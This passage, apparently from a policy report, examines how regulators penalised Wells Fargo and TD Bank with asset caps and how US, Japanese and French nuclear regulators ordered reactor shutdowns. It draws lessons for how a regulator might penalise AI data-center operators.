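Wells Fargo estimated that the cap would cut its 2018 profit by $300 to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). The yearly loss must have grown later, because the bank fell further behind the size it would otherwise have reached.

A simple calculation gives a rough total for the lost profit. Suppose that without the cap Wells Fargo's assets would have grown by 4 percent a year, and that the extra assets would have earned 1 percent a year after tax, about what the bank earned on all its assets in 2025. The lost profit would be about $390 million in the first year, close to the bank's own estimate, and $5.7 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $21 billion over the seven years. If assets would have grown by only 2 percent a year, the total would be about $10 billion.

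These figures are rough, since a bank with Wells Fargo's reputation might have struggled to grow even without the cap, and the extra assets might have earned less than its existing ones. Still, the cap probably cost the bank more than the penalties, settlements and redress it paid over the fake accounts. Those payments came to more than $5 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

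### Whether the bank behaved better

The Fed concluded from the outside assessments and its own examination that Wells Fargo had met the conditions for lifting the cap. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). President Biden had appointed Barr, who ran the Fed's bank supervision until February 2025, so his support is some evidence that the decision was more than a favor from a new, more bank-friendly administration.

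Wells Fargo has exited all 12 enforcement actions it accumulated in the 2010s, and National Mortgage News reports that most of these exits came after President Trump's second term began. Regulators ended seven in less than five months of 2025. The timing makes it unclear whether they were finishing work that was already nearly complete or had lowered the standard.

Regulators also took further action against the bank while the cap was in force. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for mistreating customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, though some of that conduct was older than the cap. In September 2024 the OCC found weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering, and the resulting agreement was still in effect in March 2026.

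Wells Fargo's risk management probably improved, but slowly. The Fed was checking plans, committees and controls, so its findings are better evidence about the bank's procedures than about how customers were faring. A regulator could more easily assess a data center operator whose growth it had capped, because inspectors could check directly whether the company had run another forbidden training job.

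### Why the Fed kept the cap for seven years

Customers had little reason to object to the cap because they kept their accounts, cards and loans. The Federal Reserve had stated in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank could continue its current activities. Few people outside the bank had reason to press for an end to the cap, so the Fed could keep it in place with almost no political opposition.

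The Fed briefly loosened the cap on Wells Fargo in April 2020. Congress had created a $350 billion loan program to help small businesses keep paying their workers during the pandemic. Wells Fargo announced on a Sunday that the cap limited it to $10 billion of loan applications, as Price reported for Reuters. That Wednesday, the Fed stopped counting loans from the program, and from another that the Fed was about to start, toward the cap. The Federal Reserve (2020) also required the bank to give the benefits from both programs to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits that support small businesses.

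The Fed gave way within three days when the cap started to hurt outsiders, as one would expect from the regulator's choice described earlier. But it exempted only the loans whose restriction was causing the harm, and it made sure the bank did not profit from them. The cap on everything else stayed for five more years. It is much harder to make an exception when the penalty closes the whole business.

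The cap also put more pressure on the bank the longer it lasted. When a regulator revokes a license, most of the disruption comes in the first weeks, and customers and politicians demand that the regulator back down. Under the cap, the bank lost more profit each year that it failed to satisfy the Fed, which gave its shareholders a growing reason to want managers who could fix the problem. In 2019 the bank hired Charlie Scharf from outside as chief executive, and he made clearing the orders a priority.

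The most important reason may be that the cap continued unless the Fed decided to end it. Caution usually makes regulators lenient toward large firms, because a firm that breaks the rules keeps its license if officials do nothing. Here caution helped keep the penalty in place, because to lift the cap the Fed had to put in writing that Wells Fargo had met the conditions, and it would have been embarrassed if another scandal came out the next month.

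The growth cap partly solves the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which officials abandon a threat once carrying it out no longer suits them. The Fed had to make only one difficult decision, in 2018, when public anger was high. It could have lifted the cap at any time afterward, but only by openly declaring the bank fit to grow.

A growth cap has little effect on a firm that doesn't want to grow. Wells Fargo had plans that its cap kept it from pursuing. In 2026 the large AI developers are adding computing power as fast as they can get it, so a cap would constrain them too, though much less if demand for AI fell.

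### TD Bank, 2024

Regulators also imposed such a cap on TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank. They had used one only on Wells Fargo before, according to American Banker's *TD money laundering woes, CFPB rule 1033 and other bank news*. ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024) summarizes the Justice Department's case that TD's program for preventing money laundering failed to comply with the law from January 2014 to October 2023. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty, and TD agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to four agencies.

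The bank had admitted to a conspiracy whose aims included laundering money, but its plea did not trigger a hearing on its charter under section 93(d). Prosecutors had charged it under the general federal conspiracy law, section 371 of Title 18, which section 93(d) does not list. TD's American holding company pleaded guilty separately to violations of the monitoring rules, but a holding company has no bank charter to lose. Neither plea obliged the Comptroller to do anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who often criticizes large banks, accused the Justice Department of legal maneuvering to spare TD the worst consequences. Whether or not prosecutors intended it, their choice of charges protected the bank's charter, as the deferred prosecution had protected HSBC's.

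TD's two US banks therefore kept their charters, and the OCC capped their combined assets at the level of September 30, 2024. TD Bank Group (2024) put that level at $434 billion and said the cap did not apply to its investment bank, TD Securities, or to its businesses outside the United States. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also bars TD from opening a branch or entering a new market without permission. Before the bank pays dividends, its board must certify that it is spending enough on fixing its controls.

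If TD misses the deadline in its approved plan, the OCC may also order it to shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of noncompliance. After the first order, TD would have 30 days to propose how to shrink and, once the OCC accepted the proposal, 60 days to do it.

The first reduction could take as much as $30 billion from the initial $434 billion. Three reductions at the maximum rate would leave $349 billion, a loss of about a fifth, and ten would leave about half. A bank that kept resisting would lose its business gradually, so its customers would have time to move and the regulator would never have to close it in a single day. The threat is believable mainly because each cut is small. Customers would still suffer some harm, because a shrinking bank will sell loans, turn away deposits or close branches. The OCC would also have to decide each year whether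 to order the next cut, whereas the Wells Fargo cap was so durable because it stayed in place without a new decision.

Before anyone forced it to shrink, TD announced that it would reduce its American assets by roughly 10 percent, partly by selling loans and leaving some lines of business, to make room under the cap for its main customers. Raymond Chun became the parent company's chief executive in February 2025, about two months earlier than planned.

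It is less clear why the OCC chose to impose a cap. In a 2023 speech, Michael Hsu, then the acting Comptroller, had described a sequence of steps from private warnings to public orders, then growth limits, and finally breaking up a bank. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* reports that the order's wording implied that TD met Hsu's standard for repeat offenders, but that the OCC would not comment on the earlier stages. Some observers complained about how little the agency had documented. If other banks cannot see which failures led to the cap, they will find it harder to judge their own risk of one.

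### Whether the banks got off lightly

Many critics think all these penalties were too weak, because banks that had helped drug cartels or cheated customers stayed in business. The House staff report cites an analyst who calculated that HSBC's penalty equaled about five weeks of the bank's income, and *The Economist*, which noted that HSBC's share price rose on the day the settlement was announced. Prosecutors charged none of HSBC's executives or employees. Shareholders bore the penalty, though many of them had probably never heard of the Mexican accounts.

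This criticism is strong as far as HSBC is concerned. The settlement left the bank's business largely alone, and investors were evidently relieved. It applies less well to Wells Fargo, which probably gave up at least $10 billion in profit. The main reply to the critics is that regulators carried out the caps and the suspension, whereas nobody even scheduled a hearing to terminate one of these banks' charters. If the Fed had been able to choose only between closing Wells Fargo and fining it, it would almost certainly have settled for a fine. (Regulators do close banks that run out of money, but they usually transfer the customers to another bank over a weekend.)

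The penalties may still have done little to deter other banks. TD's violations began in January 2014, about 13 months after the HSBC settlement, and continued for years after BNP's guilty plea and the Wells Fargo cap. TD kept underspending on controls even though all three cases were public. But TD is only one bank, and others may have tightened their controls and so avoided similar cases. Wells Fargo's growth was also capped for a different kind of misconduct, so TD may not have expected a cap for money laundering until it received one.

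Regulators could have gone further against individuals, because removing an executive barely harms customers. They did this to some extent at Wells Fargo, where the bank replaced four directors in the year of the cap. In 2020 the OCC banned former chief executive John Stumpf from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million. But National Mortgage News reports that in 2025 the OCC settled its cases against three other former executives for $150,000 in total, after seeking $18.5 million.

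## US nuclear plants: shutdown orders without license revocation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has shut down entire plants, whereas bank regulators punished Wells Fargo and TD but let them continue most of their business. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. From 2002 to 2004 it kept the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed after acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. Each shutdown lasted about two years and cost the owner hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither owner lost its license.

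### What the NRC can do to a plant

The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, demand information, or order the modification, suspension or revocation of a license. Its fines are small for companies that run nuclear plants. In 2004 the maximum was $120,000 per violation per day, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Orders are much more powerful, and the NRC can make one effective immediately, before any hearing, if public health or safety requires it or the violation was willful.

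Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to revoke a license for false statements in the application or for violations of the license or the agency's rules. It can also revoke one if it learns of conditions that would have led it to refuse the original application. If the public still needs the plant after its license is revoked, the government may take possession of it under section 188 and keep it running, but must pay the owner just compensation.

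The NRC appears never to have revoked an operating power reactor's license for a violation. GAO counted only one enforcement order to shut an operating power plant in the agency's first 28 years, the 1987 order to Peach Bottom, which was a suspension. No revocation is known since then. The NRC's public list, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, which goes back to 1996, uses a single label for orders to modify, suspend and revoke licenses, so an "order" there is not necessarily a revocation.

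GAO's count seems to leave out shutdowns that did not follow misconduct, such as those in March 1979, when the NRC ordered five plants to close because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The agency has also shortened licenses for reasons unrelated to conduct. In 2022 it moved the end of Peach Bottom's renewed license from the 2050s to the 2030s because of a flaw in the environmental review, as the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* explains.

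### The oversight table

Since 2000 the NRC has graded most inspection findings by how much they reduce safety, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. It combines them with statistics on each plant's performance and uses a table, the Action Matrix, to decide how far to intervene. In simplified form, the table works like this:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
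|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white findings | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | A yellow finding, or several white ones in one area of safety | A broader inspection and a meeting with senior NRC managers |
| 4 | A red finding, several yellow ones, or problems that persist | A large team inspection, an improvement plan and possibly an order |
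| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the company can run the plant safely | The plant may not operate, and the NRC orders its license modified, suspended or revoked |

This is a pyramid of sanctions like Ayres and Braithwaite's, but it escalates by adding inspections instead of raising fines. According to GAO, the NRC does not normally fine companies for violations it handles this way, unless the violations were willful, obstructed the agency's work or had actual consequences for safety.

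A company can roughly predict the consequences of a yellow finding, whereas other banks could not predict what similar violations would bring when the OCC capped TD. Moving a plant through the first four columns is almost mechanical. Moving it to the fifth depends on whether officials still trust the operator, so the table does little to solve the commitment problem at the step where it is hardest.

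### Peach Bottom, 1987

In June 1985 an NRC inspector at Peach Bottom saw a reactor operator who seemed to be asleep. The agency discussed it with the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. A year later the NRC fined the company over a series of operator errors and warned its chairman about complacency, but operators continued to sleep on duty. Between 1970 and 1987 the plant received eight notices of violation and the company paid $485,000 in penalties, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989).

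On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room staff at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant were sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the company running the plant to shut down one of its two working reactors within 36 hours and to keep the other, which was already down for refueling, closed. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says investigators found that control room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties during at least the previous five months, especially on the night shift, and that managers either knew or should have known. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once.

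The NRC issued the order because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. Nobody had been hurt, and the order did not depend on an equipment fault. A lack of reasonable assurance is much easier to establish than a crime or an imminent accident.

Philadelphia Electric could not restart the plant until the NRC approved a plan for fixing the problem. In its first plan, submitted in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of new operators, and a culture left over from running coal and oil plants. The NRC set the plan aside in October because it did not address the company's failure to notice and correct its own problems. The company then reorganized its nuclear business, and its chairman and president retired in March 1988. The NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988 in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia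 Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

According to a memo on a commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), about half of the new managers had come from outside the company, which now promoted people for performance instead of seniority. The company had also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April to lift the order.

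GAO judged that the NRC had handled the restart reasonably but noted that the agency had no written criteria for such decisions. Without written criteria, the NRC had a lot of leverage, because the company could not demand to reopen after completing a set list of requirements. The company was also left uncertain about what it had to do to reopen.

The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and fines. The company's $1.25 million fine was the largest in the NRC's history at the time, but only about half a percent of that total. The agency's staff wanted a fine anyway, to further deter other companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, the first it had sought from individual operators.

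The NRC's staff considered revoking the operators' personal licenses but decided against it because the operators had been candid and had completed retraining, managers bore much of the blame, and the plant would be safer with some experienced people in the control room. The shift superintendents lost their licenses automatically when the company removed them from licensed work.

Customers kept their power throughout the shutdown because the company could buy electricity elsewhere, so the collateral harm was mostly financial. The purchases cost the company an extra $5 million a month, according to a newspaper report cited by Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group.

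The NRC was more lenient in 2007, when a video showed security guards asleep at the same plant and the agency let the reactors keep running. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists found no apparent reason for the difference. One likely reason is that a sleeping guard does not leave a reactor unattended.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2004

The NRC's staff prepared a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant and then dropped it. In reactors like Davis-Besse's, metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. In early 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, pressure could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape, which might lead to a meltdown.

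In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why waiting would be safe. Inspection required a shutdown. By November 1, ten of these twelve plants had inspected or agreed to do so. D.C. Cook in Michigan got a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant refueled at the end of March.

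The NRC's staff had good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse, because cracks had turned up at all six of the other American reactors from the same manufacturer. On November 21 the agency's senior manager sent the five commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The agency's lawyers had no objection. In a cover memo, the director of the reactor office had called further operation without an inspection "unacceptable".

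About six days later, a senior NRC manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the draft, and asked what he could offer to avoid it. That afternoon, the company offered to lower the reactor's temperature slightly, take steps to respond better to an accident, and shut the reactor down on February 16.

The next day a group of NRC staff voted on the offer, and three of them still wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then called a second vote on a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to come loose before February 16. Everybody agreed it was unlikely. The NRC accepted the offer and never issued the order.

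Davis-Besse shut in February as agreed. In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a hole in the lid about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the leaking water had corroded through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to keep the water in. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but cautioned that this was very uncertain.

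The agency then required the company to get its approval before restarting the plant. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's management, and had spent about $640 million on the outage and repairs by the time the NRC approved a restart in March 2004. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, the agency's largest fine according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*. FirstEnergy also paid $28 million to settle a Justice Department case over misleading information given to the NRC. Together these penalties were about 5 percent of the cost of the outage. The NRC kept the plant under extra oversight for several years after the restart.

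### The argument over the owner's finances

In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the NRC's own Inspector General concluded that the agency allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The company had told NRC officials about that cost and warned that closing the plant might affect northwestern Ohio's winter power supply. One NRC manager had written in an email that it would be "clearly punitive" to shut plants that would then sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment.

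The Inspector General also found that the staff had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before they would shut a plant, although the regulations allowed a shutdown if they lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The staff's standard was nearly impossible to meet, because the only way to prove that the nozzles leaked was to shut the plant and inspect them.

The staff had also weakened their position by choosing December 31 mostly for convenience. When aides to the commissioners asked why the plant would be safe on that day but not in the first week of January, the staff had no good answer. A regulator enforcing a limit on AI training might likewise struggle to explain why a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP was dangerous enough to close a data center when one of 0.9 × 10^24 was legal. Any fixed limit is partly arbitrary, so a licensing law should make exceeding it a violation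 whether or not the regulator can prove that the particular run was dangerous.

NRC chairman Richard Meserve replied for the commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He agreed that the staff should have documented their decision sooner but called the rest of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The August request had always allowed companies to justify a later date, he wrote, and the staff had considered cost only after agreeing that a short delay was safe. The cracks turned out to be about as large as the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it. He had no doubt that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made an adequate safety case.

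GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had kept so few records. It found nothing in them to support or refute the charge about money, and the agency had not written down its reasons until a year after the decision. GAO did find serious problems with the risk estimate that some officials said they had relied on. The NRC had put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a leak at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370:

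1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year

Under its guidance for license changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk. The NRC's estimate of the added risk was over five times that, and was probably too low because it ignored corrosion. But for the seven weeks of extra operation, the NRC calculated a risk of only about 1 in 200,000. The NRC (2004) denied that its estimate had exceeded the levels it generally accepts.

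The delay probably contributed little to the corrosion, which had gone undetected for at least four years, according to an NRC inspection team cited by GAO. A December inspection would have revealed it about two months earlier. The Inspector General's account of the staff's reasoning is still persuasive, because much of it comes from their own interviews and emails. Most of them probably sincerely thought the delay was safe, and then chose it because of the cost. An official who expects a closure to be expensive may also be easier to convince that it is unnecessary.

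The NRC may have overestimated how hard FirstEnergy would fight a shutdown. The company's nuclear president told investigators that he would have closed the plant voluntarily if the NRC's technical staff had remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough. The director of the NRC's reactor office confirmed that the company had told the agency this. Yet one senior official had described litigation as a heavy burden that made the NRC reluctant to act in unclear cases.

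### Political spending and inspections

*Flexing Muscle* (2005), a study by the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, provides broader evidence than the Davis-Besse case on whether a company's power affects how the NRC treats it. Gordon and Hafer suggest that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Regulators expect more trouble from challenging a large donor, so they leave it alone more often, which gives the donor less reason to comply.

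Gordon and Hafer's formal model makes two main predictions. Large political donors should comply less than small ones but also receive less monitoring, and companies with publicly visible problems should reduce their political spending. Gordon and Hafer tested these predictions by comparing NRC inspection data for 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and weaker support for the second.

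The study suggests that political spending can protect a company well before anyone considers closing its plant. In the compliance condition given earlier, less inspection lowers the chance of detection (d), and a regulator that wants to avoid a fight is also less likely to impose a severe penalty (q).

The correlation may not be causal, because companies that spend heavily on politics may differ from others in size, experience or the age of their reactors, and statistical controls may not capture all of these differences. The study also covers only routine monitoring, so it cannot show that donations would have stopped an order like the one at Peach Bottom. Large AI developers have at least as much political influence as an electric utility. A regulator could limit the effect of that influence on monitoring by fixing the number of inspections in advance.

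### Why a safety shutdown is easier to order than revocation

The two long shutdowns were harsher than most punishments, so the NRC's reluctance to revoke licenses is not simply reluctance to hurt large companies. An official can justify a safety shutdown by the harm it prevents. The NRC only had to decide whether it could trust Philadelphia Electric to run a reactor that week, not what the company deserved. Revoking the license as punishment would have become harder to justify as time passed. By 1989 the company had new leaders and retrained operators, and revocation would have permanently closed a plant that the NRC now considered fit to run.

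A shutdown order that allows a restart also gives the owner a reason to cooperate. Philadelphia Electric had more to gain from satisfying the NRC than from fighting it in court. If the NRC had revoked the license, the company would have had little to lose by litigating for years.

The plant also survives a shutdown. The NRC originally licensed reactors for 40 years, so two years offline is about 5 percent of the license term. If the agency has made a mistake, it can let the plant reopen with most of the investment still there.

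Once a plant is closed, caution gives officials a reason to keep it closed. In November 2001 Davis-Besse was running, and the NRC's staff wanted something close to proof before stopping it. Four months later the plant was down, and the company had to prove it was safe, which took two years. The discovery of a hole in the reactor vessel head explains much of the change, but officials would also now be blamed for approving a restart too early. The same kind of caution kept the growth cap on Wells Fargo for seven years.

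Even a safety shutdown becomes difficult when many plants have the same fault. Acharya and Yorulmazer described the same problem for banks that fail together. In 2002, Nuclear Engineering International reported, US energy undersecretary Robert Card said that if half the nuclear fleet closed for six months, the country would need nearly twice as much natural gas. "It can't be done," he said. Japan later managed without nearly all of its reactors, but at great expense.

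A data center regulator could use the NRC's approach by ordering a developer to stop training until it showed that it could control what ran on its machines. Preventing another forbidden run would be enough reason for the order, so the order would be harder to justify if the company had already made one forbidden model and clearly did not plan another.

A long shutdown of a whole site would also do more damage to a data center than to a reactor. If AI chips last five years, two years offline would use up 40 percent of their life. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so after subtracting the electricity saved, the owner would bear about $16 billion in costs over those two years with no computing to sell. Its customers might also be unable to find replacement computing, whereas Philadelphia Electric could buy power from neighboring utilities. A regulator that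 wanted a reversible penalty would have to keep the shutdown short, limit it to training, or let the owner move the chips to another licensed site.

### The NRC's independence since 2025

Five commissioners run the NRC. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, but by law the president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The rule was meant to keep commissioners from losing their jobs over decisions that a large utility or the White House disliked.

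President Trump has weakened this independence. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations for White House review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. In May, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens, and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In June the president dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC's website listed work under Executive Order 14300 among the critical activities that would continue.

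Supporters of these changes argue that the NRC had become so slow and cautious that it kept safe reactors from being built. That complaint about licensing is reasonable, and the NRC could approve new plants faster without weakening enforcement at existing ones. There is no public evidence that the White House has stopped the NRC from closing an unsafe plant.

Still, Davis-Besse shows how a goal of reducing burdens can affect a close decision. The NRC already had such a goal in 2001, and the director of its reactor office cited it to explain why he considered the owner's costs. Neither the Inspector General nor GAO reported any pressure from the president. Commissioners who can be dismissed also have a personal reason to avoid closing a plant the White House wants open. This makes closure politically harder and lowers q for a company with friends in government. It could raise q for a company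 out of favor, as Anthropic's supporters suspected in June 2026.

Outside scrutiny may matter more when commissioners are less secure. The Inspector General and GAO questioned the people involved in the Davis-Besse order, and the public learned from this how the NRC had dropped it. In the six months to March 2026, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) was still investigating the agency's decisions, including an alleged departure from the NRC's goal for the risk of core damage. Congress could require a data center regulator to publish its reasons whenever it dropped a draft shutdown order. The regulator could still give in to a powerful licensee, but it would have to explain the decision while people had time to object.

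## Reactors closed in countries that relied on them: Japan, France and Germany

When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, the plant's owner could buy replacement power from its neighbors. A country that gets much of its electricity from reactors has more to lose by stopping them, so closures there are a better test of the claim that nobody closes a facility the public depends on. Nuclear power supplied about 72 percent of French electricity in 2016, about 30 percent of Japan's before 2011, and 22 percent of Germany's in 2010. Authorities in all three countries have nevertheless stopped several reactors at once, sometimes at great expense.

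### Japan: most of the reactors were already off

Japan lost nearly all its nuclear power before any of its recent enforcement cases. Its 54 reactors had all stopped within 14 months of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, and only 15 have restarted since, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal instead, and in the summer of 2011 the government ordered large electricity users in the east to cut peak demand by 15 percent. The government later estimated that the extra fuel cost up to ¥3.6 trillion a year, about $36 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

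Before the accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission outside that ministry.

In April 2021 the NRA effectively banned the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima plant, from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity at about 8,200 MW. TEPCO had reported damaged or faulty intruder detectors and the unauthorized use of an ID card. The NRA rated these lapses red, its worst rating, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. It then forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company could not load a reactor. The ban would last until the NRA returned the plant to "Category 1", its ordinary level of inspection, according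 to TEPCO's *Receipt of Order Issued by NRA* (2021). No commercial nuclear facility in Japan had received such an order before, according to *TEPCO banned from restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant over safety flaws* (Flin, 2021). The NRA lifted the ban on December 27, 2023, after more than 32 months.

The order took no electricity off the grid. Of the two reactors TEPCO most wanted to restart, unit 6 had been offline since 2012 and unit 7 since 2011. Restarting both would have raised TEPCO's earnings by an estimated ¥100 billion ($706 million) a year, so the ban cost it at most about ¥270 billion ($1.9 billion). The actual cost was probably much lower, because neither unit was ready to restart. Unit 7's safety upgrades were unfinished when the order came, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the local governments had not consented to a restart. After the ban ended, TEPCO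 needed two more years to restart unit 6, which returned to commercial operation in April 2026. Unit 7 is still offline. Its restart will be delayed by more than a year because TEPCO is late in building a required anti-terrorism facility there, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

The NRA's decision to keep the ban in place is better evidence of its independence than the original order, because keeping the ban was harder than issuing it. Fuel prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Tokyo area came close to blackouts that year, and in August the prime minister said he wanted units 6 and 7 and other reactors restarted. The NRA kept the ban for another 16 months, until its inspectors were satisfied.

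The NRA has also forced running reactors to stop. Once it approves the detailed plans for upgrading a reactor, the utility has five years to build a backup control facility for use after a terrorist attack. In 2019 several companies said they would be late, and the NRA refused to extend the deadline. Kyushu Electric therefore shut its two Sendai reactors in March and May 2020, and both stayed off for seven or eight months. The rule set the date of the closure, much as Kydland and Prescott would recommend, so officials did not have to choose when to act. The company could also plan for replacement power a year ahead.

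In November 2024 the NRA refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart, which was its hardest decision for an owner to reverse. The reactor, of about 1,200 MW, had been idle since 2011, and the refusal was the first under the post-Fukushima rules. A review team had concluded that the possibility of an active fault under the reactor building "cannot be denied", according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*. That wording leaves the burden of proof with the owner, whereas at Davis-Besse the NRC's staff had come to think that they needed to prove the danger themselves. ABC News noted that the refusal went against the government's policy of restarting as many reactors as it could. But the NRA took almost nine years to reach its decision, and the owner kept its license and could apply again.

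### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant lies where geologists expect a very large earthquake. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the company to stop the reactors there. He had no legal power to order a shutdown, but Chubu agreed within days.

To restart two of them, Chubu had to show the NRA how strong the worst shaking might be. It said it had generated 20 simulated earthquakes and chosen the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how its employees actually picked the simulation they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. Senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

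In 2023 the NRA considered the company's estimate "generally appropriate", and it began asking questions only after an outside tip in February 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. The company overwrote some of the data after the NRA had started investigating. The NRA's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

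Chubu withdrew its restart applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. It expects a special loss of about ¥380 billion (roughly $2.5 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), mostly from writing down the plant and related assets. This changes its forecast for the year from a profit of ¥160 billion to a loss of ¥21.5 billion (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). The company insists that it is not decommissioning the plant. In late November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced discipline for seven former executives. It asked the retired president who had been in charge at the time to return half of six months' pay (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

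At the start of December, the NRA itself had still not imposed a penalty. Its staff had provisionally rated the fraud at the most severe of four levels and were about to present this finding to the commissioners, according to 西部网's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026). Officials expected to punish the company before the end of the year, according to a Xinhua report of the same title (张, 2026).

So Chubu lost billions of dollars before the regulator decided on any sanction. Chubu needed an approval that it could no longer expect soon, and the NRA could withhold it without cutting off anyone's electricity. Halting a developer's next data center, as suggested earlier, would have the same advantage. Hamaoka is weaker evidence about plants that are running, because it doesn't show whether the NRA would have closed three working reactors over the same fraud.

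### France: a third of the fleet offline, then a whole plant

France is a harder test because its reactors were running and the country had no comparable source of power. The state also owned about 85 percent of the operator, EDF, so it would bear most of the losses from a closure. The regulator at the time, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), had been independent of the ministries since 2006, with five commissioners serving single six-year terms.

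The first case began when tests on a reactor vessel for a new plant at Flamanville found areas of steel with too much carbon, which makes steel more likely to crack under stress. EDF then found that 18 operating reactors might have the same fault in their steam generators, which pass the reactor's heat to the water that drives the turbines. Twelve of the 18 had parts from a Japanese forge with especially high carbon levels. On October 18, 2016, ASN gave EDF three months to test the last five of these twelve, which could produce about 5,000 MW between them. EDF maintained that the parts were safe and would have preferred to test them during planned outages.

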